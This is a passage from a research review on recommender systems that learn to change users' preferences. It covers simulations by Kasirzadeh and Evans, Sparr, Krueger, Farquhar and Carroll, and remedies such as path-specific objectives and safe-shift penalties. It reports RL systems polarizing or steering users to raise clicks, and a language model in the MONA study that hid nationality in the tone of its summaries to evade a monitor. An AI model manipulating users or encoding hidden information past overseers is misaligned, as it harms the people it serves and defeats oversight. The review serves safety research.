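After training, Kasirzadeh and Evans ran the policy for 10,000 episodes with each of the five users. They plotted how often it chose each source at each step, along with the average reward. With left-wing users, the session had three phases:

1. In roughly the first quarter, the recommender mixed centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed what the user liked.
2. In roughly the second quarter, it showed mainly right-wing posts, although the user rarely clicked on them.
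3. In roughly the second half, it showed mainly left-wing posts, which the user now clicked on more often.

With right-wing users, it did the reverse in the second and third phases. When Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained the recommender several times, it learned the same strategy with small variations.

The same phases appeared with four users outside the training population. Two were more extreme, with click probabilities of 0.5 for their own side and 0.05 for everything else. The other two disliked the centre. The left-wing one, for example, had probabilities of 0.35 for left-wing posts, 0.05 for centrist posts and 0.2 for right-wing posts. The test is modest because the new users followed the same influence rule, but it shows that the policy responds to a user's clicks and had not merely memorized the five training profiles.

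With the centrist, the recommender instead chose sources in proportion to the user's initial preferences. The centrist is a useful partial control, because the influence rule doesn't apply to this user and the polarizing phase is missing. Kasirzadeh and Evans take the result to mean that the recommender had recognized it could not influence this user. But a recommender that had identified a centrist would show only centrist posts, which would get 12 clicks on average, while mixing the sources in proportion to preferences would get about 9. More likely, the policy often misclassifies the centrist as a partisan after a few chance clicks, and the plots average over episodes in which it classified the user differently.

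### The influence rule

Kasirzadeh and Evans built an environment with a causal effect that an agent could exploit, to see whether it would. They acknowledge that they did not try to simulate polarization accurately. The experiment is a fair test of their question, but it can't show that real users react as the simulated ones do.

The simulation's parameters let a recommender gain substantially more clicks by polarizing users. In a session of 30 posts with a strong partisan, polarization starts to increase total clicks at a factor of about 1.026, as calculated earlier, and the simulation's average is 1.055. If every opposed post had exactly this average effect, the best plan for someone known from the start to be a strong left user would be 11 right-wing posts followed by 19 left-wing ones. That would get 14.8 clicks, against 12 for left-wing posts alone. For a moderate left user, the best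 plan would start with 14 right-wing posts and raise the total from 9 clicks to 11.6.

These effects are large for a single session. Six right-wing posts make the moderate left user click on left-wing posts more often than the strong left user did at the beginning, and thirteen would double her click rate. The simulated users also never close the app after a run of irritating posts, and they never calm down. If they did either, the recommender would get less reward from polarizing them.

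Other simplifications may have the opposite effect. With more than 30 posts, the recommender would have longer to benefit from a permanent change in a user. The rule also allows only one kind of influence, and Kasirzadeh and Evans expect others to be exploitable. In one of their examples, a drinks company's advertisements show people drinking its product after a game of basketball. A recommender could learn to show basketball posts first, so that some users become interested in the sport, and then show the advertisement. In another, posts about a certain singer get unusually high engagement, so the recommender shows them to people with no interest in her to turn some of them into fans.

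### What the baselines reveal

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy with two others. One recommends sources at random throughout. The other, which they describe as a crude imitation of a bandit, recommends at random for the first ten posts and then always picks the source with the highest average reward so far. The bandit-like policy received about as much reward as the learned one. They think this adds to the concern, because training repeatedly produced policies that tamper even though policies that did not exploit tampering received similar rewards.

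However, the bandit-like policy also polarizes users, as the paper notes in passing. Its random phase of ten posts includes on average more than three from the opposing side. The table shows the estimated effect on the strong left user, again with a fixed factor of 1.055. The estimates simplify the learned strategy to seven posts split evenly between left and centre, then eight right-wing and fifteen left-wing posts, and assume that the bandit-like policy settles on left-wing posts after its random phase.

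| Policy | Right-wing posts | Left-wing click rate at the end | Expected clicks | Expected clicks if posts changed nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing posts only | 0 | 0.40 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Seven test posts, then left-wing posts only | 0 | 0.40 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Learned strategy, simplified | 8 | 0.61 | 11.8 | 8.6 |
| Bandit-like policy | 3.3 | 0.48 | 11.7 | 10.0 |
| Random policy | 10 | 0.67 | 7.2 | 6.0 |

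On these estimates, the learned strategy and the bandit-like policy get about the same number of clicks, as in the experiment. But 1.7 of the bandit-like policy's clicks come from accidental polarization, so it doesn't show how many clicks a recommender would get without changing its users. A better comparison is the policy that tests the user and then serves her present tastes. The learned strategy beats it by less than one click in 30. In this simulation, tampering increases clicks, but only slightly once the recommender has to use part of the session to work out who the user is. On a real platform, with much noisier data, a learner might easily miss an advantage that small.

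The last column matters most for deciding whether the learned strategy exploits tampering. Under Definition 2, that depends on how the policy would differ if recommendations left later preferences unchanged, and neither baseline shows this. The direct test would be to set the polarization factor to 1, retrain the recommender in the same way and compare the two policies. Kasirzadeh and Evans don't report this test, although it would need only a small change to their public code. It would probably confirm their interpretation, because without influence, eight right-wing posts in the middle of a left-wing user's session would lose clicks, and the simplified strategy would do much worse than serving her tastes.

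The random policy polarizes the strong left user more than the learned strategy does, because it shows her ten right-wing posts on average. A feed of only left-wing posts doesn't polarize her at all. Oddly, then, a balanced feed does the most damage under this influence rule, and an echo chamber is harmless. This is a problem for Carroll and colleagues' idea of measuring a recommender against a random feed. In this simulation, that standard would treat a large amount of polarization as natural and barely penalize a recommender that polarized its users about as much as the random feed.

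### Tests with other algorithms and other users

The points about the influence rule and the baselines apply to simulations generally. *Studying the societal impact of recommender systems using simulation*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes the result of any simulation study as a statement about a model, not a real platform. Simulation's advantage is that researchers can isolate the variables that interest them. The post also warns that most simulation studies of algorithmic systems rely on code written from scratch, which makes bugs more likely and results harder to reproduce.

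Kasirzadeh and Evans list similar limits in their conclusion. They call their environment highly abstracted and say it shows that tampering can happen but does less to show how it would look in practice. They suggest simulations with more sources, longer episodes, users whose tastes also change for reasons unrelated to the recommender, and effects that match those observed in real people. They also want to see a similar result with deep Q-learning, because it is closer to what large platforms use.

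Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), had already tried something close to the last of these. Its main inspiration was the 2021 preprint, but it used a different simulation. Each simulated user has a single political belief between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and every post has a position on the same scale. If d is the post's position minus the user's belief, the belief moves in proportion to d(1 − d²). A post less than 1 away therefore attracts the user, and a post further away repels her. For example, a user at 0.2 moves towards a post at 0.5, but a post at −1 pushes her further right.

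The effect grows as the user clicks on more posts, which represents growing trust in the platform, and shrinks as her views approach an extreme. Users leave if they see too many posts they dislike. When Sparr recommended posts at random to 1,000 users, all of them had left after about 80 recommendations.

He trained his recommenders with Apex-DQN, a version of deep Q-learning that gathers experience from many copies of the environment at once. One recommender earned a point for every click and lost a point when a user left. A second earned points only for clicks on far-left and far-right posts, and a third only for clicks on posts near the centre. He compared these with random recommendations and a baseline that sampled the types of post for 25 steps, then showed only the type with the highest click rate. The figures below are for the same 1,000 simulated users under every recommender.

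| Recommender | Click rate | Share of users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.17 | 100% |
| Simple baseline | 0.61 | 20% |
| Deep RL, paid for every click | 0.60 | 15% |
| Deep RL, paid for clicks on extreme posts | 0.59 | 18% |
| Deep RL, paid for clicks on moderate posts | 0.51 | 23% |

The recommender that earned points for extreme clicks moved nearly all its remaining users to one end of the scale or the other. It first showed users slightly to the left or right posts they agreed with, then extreme ones once they trusted the platform. Much like Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender, it also learned to show far-left posts to some users on the moderate right, whom those posts would push further right. It lost almost half of the users in the centre, who had the furthest to move.

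The recommender that earned points for every click is the relevant one for user tampering, and it changed beliefs only a little. It gathered users around one position on the left and one on the right, and at the end there were no far-right users. Sparr notes that this could count as more polarization because the average distance between users grew, although fewer held extreme views.

The causal diagram permits an incentive for this recommender to shift beliefs, because it learned over long sessions and beliefs affected its later clicks. Sparr says it has no such incentive, and so expected it to leave beliefs mostly alone. The more likely reason for it to do so is that changing users would gain it few extra clicks. In his simulation, the chance of a click depends on how far a post is from the user's belief, and extreme users are no keener to click than moderate ones. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's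 simulation, every opposed post makes a partisan keener to click.

The difference between the two results therefore probably has more to do with the users than with the algorithm. Sparr changed both, so his thesis is not a replication and can't show whether deep Q-learning would find the three-phase strategy in the original environment. It does support a weak form of one part of Russell's claim, because beliefs clustered in a few narrow ranges, which makes users easier to serve. But beliefs also clustered under the simple baseline, which does no planning, so the clustering did not require a learned strategy.

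*Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* (2024) gives a stronger demonstration of steering, but with a reward designed for it. It uses proximal policy optimization, a widely used deep-RL algorithm, to control a simulated population whose opinions and recommendations affect each other. The reward falls as people's opinions move away from a target the designer picked. This is evidence that deep RL can find ways to steer opinions in a complicated model, but not that a recommender trained on engagement would have an incentive to do so. Sparr makes the same distinction about his own polarizing recommender, and says his thesis is not meant to prove that such tampering is happening or is possible with current methods.

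All of these recommenders face users who react by fixed rules. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) instead models users who choose how much to click in order to protect their opinions. In its main example, a user firmly against an issue (−1) keeps seeing articles in favour of it (+1). If she clicks on everything, as users do in earlier models, her opinion settles at a weighted average of the two positions, which is −0.2 if her starting opinion has a weight of 60%. If she clicks less and less over time, her opinion returns to −1. She can also adjust her clicking so that her opinion never moves by more than a limit she has set, while still reading some of what the platform offers.

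Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated users have no such defence, since a post affects them even if they ignore it. Which model is more accurate depends on whether people are changed by what they see or only by what they choose to read. The answer also affects how many clicks the recommender gets. If users click less when they feel that a feed is pushing them, provoking them loses later clicks as well as the few lost at the time.

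### Using RL only for other stakeholders

Kasirzadeh and Evans think tampering becomes learnable when a recommender both measures success by what users observably do, such as clicking, and takes into account how a recommendation affects the success of later ones. There is no reason to use RL without considering these later effects. Dropping the behavioral measure would remove the problem, but they consider this commercially implausible because platforms need to keep their users engaged.

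*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) is less pessimistic about measuring success. It suggests that Meta could ask people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month and have its recommenders consider the answers. The feed may already have changed the people who answer, so this is only a partial safeguard. The paper also objects to treating every significant change in preference as manipulation.

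Kasirzadeh and Evans's own proposal keeps both engagement and RL but separates them. It builds on research into "multistakeholder" recommendation, the idea that a feed should also serve groups such as content creators, and society at large. They suggest an ensemble of models that decide together, each representing one group of stakeholders. The users' model would not use RL, so it would have no incentive to plan for changes in their tastes. All the others could use RL. Engagement would still be the main influence on the final choice, which they regard as a practical necessity. They present this as a direction for research and have not tested it.

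The proposal works only if the other models' rewards don't depend on how users respond. A model that represents creators could meet this condition if its reward were a fair share of recommendations for each creator, because the system sets those shares directly. But creators also care about audience size, which users' tastes affect. A model trained to increase the singer's following would learn to turn people into fans, which is what Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering in their own example.

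The same applies to a model that represents society. If its reward were lower polarization, it could increase that reward directly by changing what users believe. Similarly, Sparr's third recommender earned points only for clicks on moderate posts, and it drew its users towards the centre of the scale. Many people would prefer that outcome to the polarized one, but the recommender would still be changing its users to increase its reward.

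## Simulations of learners meant to look only one step ahead

In the causal diagrams, a recommender that counts only the next click gains nothing by changing its users, which is why Kasirzadeh and Evans want to keep RL out of the users' model. Krueger and colleagues tested whether learners given such an objective actually ignore later gains. Most did when trained on their own. But when an outer loop compared the learners and copied the best ones, they often gave up immediate reward for a later gain. One standard algorithm sometimes did so even without an outer loop.

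### Auto-induced distributional shift

Krueger and colleagues coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a system's input data that the system's own behaviour causes. A crash predictor trained on summer data will receive unfamiliar data in winter, but this shift isn't auto-induced because the predictor doesn't cause the change in weather. In one of their examples of an auto-induced shift, hospital records can make asthma patients look less likely than others to die of pneumonia, because doctors treat them more aggressively. If a hospital then treated them less aggressively because a model predicted they were at low risk, their risk would rise and the prediction would become false.

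Such shifts can also be good. When a collision alarm works, drivers brake and the collision it predicted doesn't happen. Problems arise when a system can improve its score through a shift that its designers did not want. A news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve by making better predictions or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. Much of machine learning assumes that a system's predictions don't affect its later data, so engineers can easily overlook the second possibility.

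### Two unit tests

Krueger and colleagues built two environments that serve as unit tests, which in software engineering check one small piece of a program in isolation. Each environment offers a simple way to gain later by losing now, and a learner passes if it ignores the opportunity.

The first simulation is a forecasting task. At each step the learner predicts two random numbers, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best forecast is zero for each. The first number has variance σ² when a hidden switch is on and is zero when the switch is off. The second number always has variance 1. The switch is off at the next step if the learner's current forecast of the second number is above 0.5.

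Forecasting just over 0.5 instead of 0 adds 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces it by σ² at the next step. So if σ² is greater than 0.25, the learner does better over time by making a worse forecast of the second number at every step.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Its rewards are:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
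|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |

Whatever the agent did at the previous step, defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating at the current step and lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always defects earns −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates earns 0. Cooperating gives a higher discounted return only if the discount factor γ is above 0.5, so an agent with γ = 0 should always defect. Despite its name, defecting is therefore the correct behavior here. Cooperating corresponds to showing the provocative article, which gets fewer clicks today but changes the environment so that later rewards are higher.

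The plain learners passed both tests, almost never acting on the hidden incentive. Krueger and colleagues used ordinary gradient descent for the forecasts, which adjusts the forecast a little after each error. They used REINFORCE with γ = 0 for the dilemma, an RL algorithm that makes an action more likely when it brings a high reward.

### Adding an outer loop

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a method that Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2017. It trains many learners in parallel and interrupts them after every T steps to do three things:

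1. It measures each learner's performance.
2. It overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%.
3. It randomly changes each learner's settings, such as the learning rate, so that the population keeps trying new ones.

The inner learners were as myopic as before and had the same rewards, but with large populations and short intervals, many now made the bad forecast or cooperated. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. A larger population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to cooperate a lot, and copying spreads its policy. Short intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy policies.

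A causal diagram of one myopic learner would miss this incentive, because the path to later reward runs through the process that selects which learner survives. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* makes the general point that incentives depend on the entire training setup, not only the objective. A platform that tests two versions of its feed on users and keeps the one that performs better also runs an outer loop, though a much slower one.

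### Two ways for a later reward to leak in

The obvious explanation is that the outer loop looks further ahead than the learners. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE algorithm as the outer loop. This algorithm maximized the sum of the last T rewards. Some learners cooperated, but only when T was greater than 1.

Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even at T = 1, when the outer loop received at most one reward. Krueger and colleagues propose a second mechanism to explain this, based on correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated at the previous step, so it tends to have a higher reward. The outer loop copies the agents that are doing well, whether their rewards come from their present move or earlier ones.

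In their example, five agents all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 0.5, so the outer loop replaces a second agent with a copy of it. At the next step the copy earns 0.5, because the previous move in its environment was cooperation, but the original defector earns −0.5. One step later both defectors earn −0.5, less than the three remaining cooperators, and the outer loop starts replacing them with cooperators. Defecting increases an agent's reward for only one step, so it doesn't spread.

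Correlation can mislead a single learner as well. With γ = 0, Q-learning estimates the average reward from each action. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, and the agent would defect. But the agent in this test picks the action with the higher estimate 90% of the time and a random one otherwise, so it tends to repeat its previous move. During a run of cooperation, cooperating nearly always earns 0. An occasional random defection earns 0.5 and raises the estimate for defecting until the agent switches to it. Repeated defection then earns −0.5 each time, which lowers the estimate until the agent switches back.

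In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time, and both estimates were close together. Across 30 runs, including these five, 10 agents cooperated most of the time and the rest learned to defect. Extending runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000 did not end the cooperation.

This result depends on how the agents were initialised. Krueger and colleagues had to give each agent an invented memory of having defected for a reward of −0.5 and set its initial previous move to cooperation. Without that start, the agent always learned to defect. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a myopic recommender would come to change its users in this way, but it does show that setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour.

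The failure also depends on the agent being unable to observe its own previous move. An agent that could observe it would keep separate estimates for each row of the table, and defecting is better in both rows. Real recommenders have partly the same problem, because they don't observe a user's tastes directly. Suppose weeks of partisan posts have made some readers keener on partisan posts. A bandit that averages clicks by type of post will count those extra clicks in favour of showing partisan posts to everyone, including a reader who has not yet seen any. A detailed click history would reduce this error but not necessarily remove it.

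### The same problems in language models

Work on language models offers larger-scale evidence about both mechanisms, though it doesn't deal with recommenders. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary RL with training that optimizes each step separately, using the same rewards for both. In one task, a model first rewrites a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, the correct decision always matches nationality but matches cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality.

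The model that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues trained with ordinary RL learned to hide an applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model they trained one step at a time did not, and its decisions stayed the same when the researchers changed the nationality label. This result supports the basic case for myopic training, at least where no outer loop interferes.

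The protection disappeared when the reward for the first step depended on what happened later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues had a frozen copy of a model make the loan decision from each summary, and rewarded the summary according to the result. The tone of the summaries again encoded the applicant's nationality. A recommender that optimizes only the next reward could have the same weakness if that reward is an estimate of the user's future activity based on how users behaved after similar recommendations.

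Selection is also common in the training of language models. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes training loops that run many instances of a model, carry the rewarded ones into the next round and drop the rest. In its model, the process keeps or drops each instance because of that instance's own action. This does not hold in the prisoner's dilemma test, where a reward depends partly on the previous move, or in any feed whose earlier posts have changed the reader.

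Selecting good results can strengthen an unwanted trait that accompanies them. In experiments reported in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), an independent reward model chose among a language model's candidate answers, and the chosen answers became training data. This reduced reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a scoring rule, in 65% of runs. But it reduced sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, in only 10% of runs and usually made it worse. *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment* (2026) gives a general reason. Choosing training examples amounts to weighting them, which shifts every trait that correlates with the weights, whether or not anyone meant to select for it.

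### Swapping environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. They train N learners in N copies of the environment and move each learner to a different copy at every step. A learner that cooperates then benefits the next learner in that environment instead of itself. Since the outer loop compares learners with each other, cooperation no longer helps a learner get copied.

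Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour nearly to the level of the plain learners in both unit tests. The main exception was a population of 10 with an outer step after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With Q-learning, context swapping removed the problem in every run.

### A simulated news site

To see whether the same thing could happen in a feed, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the program draws a user, with more loyal types more likely to appear. The recommender puts one type of article in the top position, and the user clicks on an article according to her type's interests. Two things then change:

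- The type's interest in the top article's topic rises, whatever the topic is. This represents the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to find a claim more believable after they have seen it before.
- The type's loyalty changes in proportion to its interest in the top article. Types that get articles they like come back more often, and badly served types make up less and less of the audience.

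The recommender is a small neural network that learns by gradient descent to predict which article a user will choose, and it does no planning. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials, each with 20 recommenders, and gave every recommender its own copy of the site. They repeated the trials with the same random seeds and an added outer loop, which replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate ones every ten steps.

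With the outer loop, the recommenders became accurate sooner, users' interests drifted earlier and further from where they started, and the audience changed faster. With or without the outer loop, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user after a few hundred steps.

Greater accuracy could itself cause greater drift, since a recommender that predicts a user's preferences well will show her the same topic repeatedly. So Krueger and colleagues also compared drift at equal levels of accuracy. The recommenders with an outer loop caused less drift than the others below 60% accuracy and more above it. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong performers can exploit the incentive that the outer loop reveals.

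That reading is plausible, but drift also raises accuracy, because an audience with narrow interests is easier to predict. A recommender may exceed 60% accuracy because its users have changed, so accuracy is a poor control. A cleaner test would keep the outer loop but change its score so that it doesn't rise when users become easier to predict.

The result also depends on the parameters. It holds when the audience starts out evenly mixed and loyalty changes faster than interests do. In the main experiment, the rates were 0.03 for loyalty and 0.003 for interests. Krueger and colleagues call the environment an extremely crude representation of reality and stress that its users change by construction. They tested whether the outer loop increases the change.

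Here, context swapping had no significant effect on the drift when combined with the outer loop, and mostly made learning harder without one. In the unit tests, the copies of the environment differ only in a single switch or previous move, but the copies of the news site become more different over time, so a recommender moved to a new copy may make wrong predictions about its audience.

### Leaving the user's preferences out of the score

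In their 2022 paper on path-specific objectives, Farquhar and colleagues used the same news site to run something close to the cleaner test. They call a part of the world a "delicate" state if it is hard to write down a reward for it and deliberate action on it can easily do harm. Political opinions are an example, since few people would want a company to decide which opinions its software should encourage. The market price of an asset can be another, because deliberately influencing it may be illegal.

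For the news site, users' interests are treated as delicate and their loyalty as ordinary, so a recommender may try to win loyalty by serving users well, but it should not try to change what they like.

A path-specific objective scores an action by the reward it would bring if the delicate state had developed as it would under some default action. If a is the action, ā the default and Z the delicate state, the score is

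E[U(a, Z_ā)]

where U is the total reward and Z_ā is the course that Z would have taken after ā. The real action affects everything else in the calculation, but it can't increase the score by changing Z.

The designer has to estimate what Z would have done. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three baselines for this. As an invented example, suppose a reader clicks on 30% of football articles, and showing her one today would raise this to 33% tomorrow.

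| Score for a football article tomorrow | How the designer gets the click rate | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | Uses the reader's changed interests | 0.33 |
| Fixed baseline | Keeps her interests as they were | 0.30 |
| State baseline | Applies a rule for how interests usually develop, here a rise of 0.005 a day | 0.305 |
| Policy baseline | Simulates her interests under another recommender, here a random one that shows football one time in ten | 0.303 |

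The fixed baseline is the same as the frozen model of the user, and suits cases where little would change anyway. The state baseline requires knowledge of how people's interests develop, and the policy baseline requires a simulator good enough to simulate the alternative policy. Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled. Under all three baselines, today's choice of article no longer affects the rate used to calculate tomorrow's score.

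Farquhar and colleagues first tried the idea on a toy problem in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and gets 10, while an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way and gets 1. When they made this second agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident and then took the short way, for an average reward of 1.43.

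They regard this adaptability as an advantage, since the agent still responds to changes it did not aim to cause. But like an updated model of the user, the agent also follows changes it caused by accident, so one accidental shift can lead to another.

On the news site, Farquhar and colleagues applied the objective to the outer loop only. The recommenders still learned from users' actual responses, but the score used to choose which of them to copy was based on the baseline interests. Over 100 random seeds, all three baselines reduced the drift in users' interests by a similar amount, with the policy baseline reducing it slightly more. Accuracy fell only slightly, and the change in loyalty stayed about the same, as they intended. The extra computation added less than 15% to the training time.

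This is better evidence that the outer loop had rewarded recommenders for changing users than the comparison at equal accuracy, since removing the credit for changed interests reduced the change in users. Context swapping did worse over the same 100 seeds. It slowed learning at first, which kept drift low, but eventually led to higher accuracy and more drift. Farquhar and colleagues point out that each recommender returns to the same copy of the site after a full rotation, so swapping weakens the incentive to change users without removing it.

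The method would be harder to apply to real people. Except for effects one step ahead, no experiment can measure a path-specific effect without further assumptions, because that would require knowing how a reader who had seen today's article would respond tomorrow if her interests had developed as though she hadn't. A simulator can compute that response, but the method then depends on how accurately the simulator models readers.

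### Drift without an incentive

Even with a path-specific objective, users' interests on the news site drifted. They also drifted somewhat when recommendations were completely random. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to the simulation's rule that users grow fonder of whatever they see. An accurate recommender shows the same topics more often, so it speeds up the drift whether or not it is rewarded for that. In their terms, the simulated users are not "stable", and removing an incentive makes a system safe only if users are stable.

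*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) defines an "impact incentive", which covers this case. An agent has one on a variable if its best behaviour would affect that variable, even as a side effect. This is broader than the instrumental control incentive.

Armstrong and Gorman (2021) make a related objection to relying on control incentives alone in *Counterfactual control incentives*. They grant that taking opinions out of the objective removes any reason to push them in a particular direction. But as Farquhar and colleagues summarize the problem, a system may still systematically influence opinions that are statistically related to its reward. Their example is a user who, given her present views, is most interested in content that would radicalize her.

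A myopic recommender can still change a reader's views if the content that changes them also gets the most immediate clicks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one kind of article gets a click 40% of the time and leaves the reader's views unchanged, while another gets a click 41% of the time and makes her slightly more partisan. A perfectly myopic recommender will always show the second kind, and she will become as partisan as she would under a system designed to change her. If the second kind got clicks only 39% of the time, the myopic recommender would never show it, but a far-sighted one might, in order to get more clicks later.

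Removing the incentive therefore prevents changes that require giving up immediate clicks, but not changes that result from recommending the most clickable articles. On the simulated news site, the second kind is unavoidable because each recommendation increases interest in its topic.

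## Simulations in which users become easier to please

A recommender can also gain by moving users towards tastes that are easier to serve, without provoking them as Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender did. This is closer to Russell's original claim. In their 2022 paper on induced preference shifts, Carroll, Russell and colleagues simulated users who engage more when their tastes lie in one particular region. An RL recommender learned to shift users' tastes to that region, far from where they started.

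### Tastes as a direction

This simulation represents each item and each user's preference as an angle on a circle. A user's engagement with an item is the cosine of the difference between the two angles, so it is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The angles don't stand for particular topics, though the paper discusses what it would mean if they were positions on a political axis.

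At each step, the recommender offers a slate, which is a mix of items, and the user picks one. She doesn't always pick the item she likes best. The probability that she picks a given item is proportional to

(share of the item in the slate) × e^(β cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the item and her preference, and β measures how consistently she follows her tastes. At β = 0 she picks at random, and at a high β she nearly always picks something close to her preference. Economists call this a logit rule.

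The user's preference then shifts, following a rule that Carroll and colleagues adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose what to like. She first guesses what later slates will contain, overestimating whatever is common in the current one. If half of a slate is football and the rest is split evenly between cooking and travel, she expects 80% football, because the rule cubes each share and then rescales the results to total 100%. She then tends to adopt preferences that she expects to bring her more engagement, which the paper calls "convenient", although her present tastes count for 90% of the calculation. Someone who expects mostly football therefore has a small reason to become keener on it.

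### Two regions where users are more predictable

The consistency β depends on where a user's preference lies, with peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. These regions attract preferences because a user who chooses more consistently gets more engagement. If a slate contains equal shares of every angle, the choice rule gives an average engagement per item of about 0.45 for a user at 80° and about 0.86 for a user at 270°. A recommender that concentrates its slates on what the user likes can reduce this difference but not remove it.

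The simulation therefore assumes the link between predictability and engagement that Russell's argument depends on. Its users must pick something from every slate, so none of them can predictably ignore everything. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and suggest adding an option to pick nothing.

The users' initial preferences cluster around 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°. The weaker region is 50° away and the stronger one 140° away. With a random feed, users drift towards the weaker region.

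### What the long horizon changed

Carroll and colleagues trained their recommenders with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which runs its current policy, makes actions that did better than expected more likely, and limits how far each update can change the policy. The discount factor was 0.99 for the RL recommender and 0 for the myopic one, and training was otherwise the same. At each step the recommender chose among six slates, each centred on a different angle. It received the user's last choice and statistical estimates of her initial and current preferences, which sped up training.

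The RL recommender moved users' preferences far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. The myopic recommender did the same to a much smaller degree. Over 1,000 simulated sessions, average total engagement was 31% higher with the RL recommender (7.49) than with the myopic one (5.71).

The ranking reverses when the same choices are judged by users' initial tastes, with a total of −0.08 for the RL recommender and 1.99 for the myopic one. An item at 270° is worth 1 to a user whose tastes have moved there, but −0.77 to a user still at 130°.

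This comparison is fairly close to the test for exploited tampering that Kasirzadeh and Evans define but don't run. If slates had no effect on preferences, a far-sighted recommender could outperform a myopic one only by learning about the user sooner, and here it already receives good estimates of her tastes. Most of the difference is therefore probably due to its influence on the user. The myopic recommender also affects users, which fits the earlier finding that preferences can drift even when the recommender has no incentive to change them.

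Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which an RL system would act on its incentive to manipulate preferences, and that an RL system might not do so in real settings. They also say that nobody has yet measured how much this kind of unwanted influence occurs in practice.

### A penalty for leaving "safe shifts"

Carroll and colleagues propose defining "safe shifts", changes in preference that designers trust, and penalizing a recommender for moving users away from them. They use the two standards described earlier, the user's initial preferences and the course her preferences would take under a random feed. The penalty is the difference between her engagement with the items she picks and what it would have been under the safe preferences. In training, this amounts to summing three equally weighted scores, which rate the same items by the user's actual tastes, her initial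 tastes and her tastes under a random feed. Unlike a path-specific objective, this sum still rewards engagement that comes from changed tastes, but the other two scores outweigh that reward. With the penalty, the RL recommender's sum of the three scores rose from 6.33 to 16.05, while engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28.

| Items judged by | Myopic | RL | Myopic with penalty | RL with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
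| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The higher sum mainly shows that training worked, because the penalized recommender learned to maximize that sum. The better evidence is that users' preferences visibly stayed closer to their starting point and to their course under a random feed. The penalty reduces engagement by about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues call slight, and leaves the penalized RL recommender with less engagement than the myopic one. A platform that adopted RL to increase engagement would have little reason to use the penalty.

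### Training on a model of the users

The penalty depends on preferences that a platform can't observe. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on logs of 7,500 simulated sessions, each ten steps long. The network estimates a user's current preference from only her past slates and choices, and the logit rule turns that estimate into a prediction of her next choice. Designers can then simulate how users would respond to a recommender before deploying it.

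An unpenalized RL recommender trained entirely on this network still changed the "real" simulated users when deployed on them. Its engagement score was 6.40, but −1.24 when measured by the users' initial tastes. A platform could therefore produce a recommender that changes its users without experimenting on them during training, if the logs contain enough information about how people change.

The network also overestimated the scores of the most harmful policies. For the RL recommender that had trained on the actual simulated users, it estimated a score of 1.28 by initial tastes, when the true score was −0.08. By the tastes users would have had under a random feed, it estimated 2.05 instead of −1.09. Its estimates for the penalized recommender were slightly too low. It still ranked the policies correctly, but a designer who relied on its estimates would have underestimated the damage. The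 overestimates probably arose because the logs came from recommenders that chose largely at random, so the network had little training data on users whom a recommender pushed steadily in one direction.

### When a changed user is worth no more

In Sparr's simulation, by contrast, extreme users are no more inclined to click than moderate ones, and the recommender rewarded for every click moved beliefs only a little. Its average effect was larger early in training than later. It mostly reinforced an existing division, since the two groups it left users in, at about −0.5 and 0.25 on his left-to-right scale, were close to the two peaks of the starting population, which he had based on US research.

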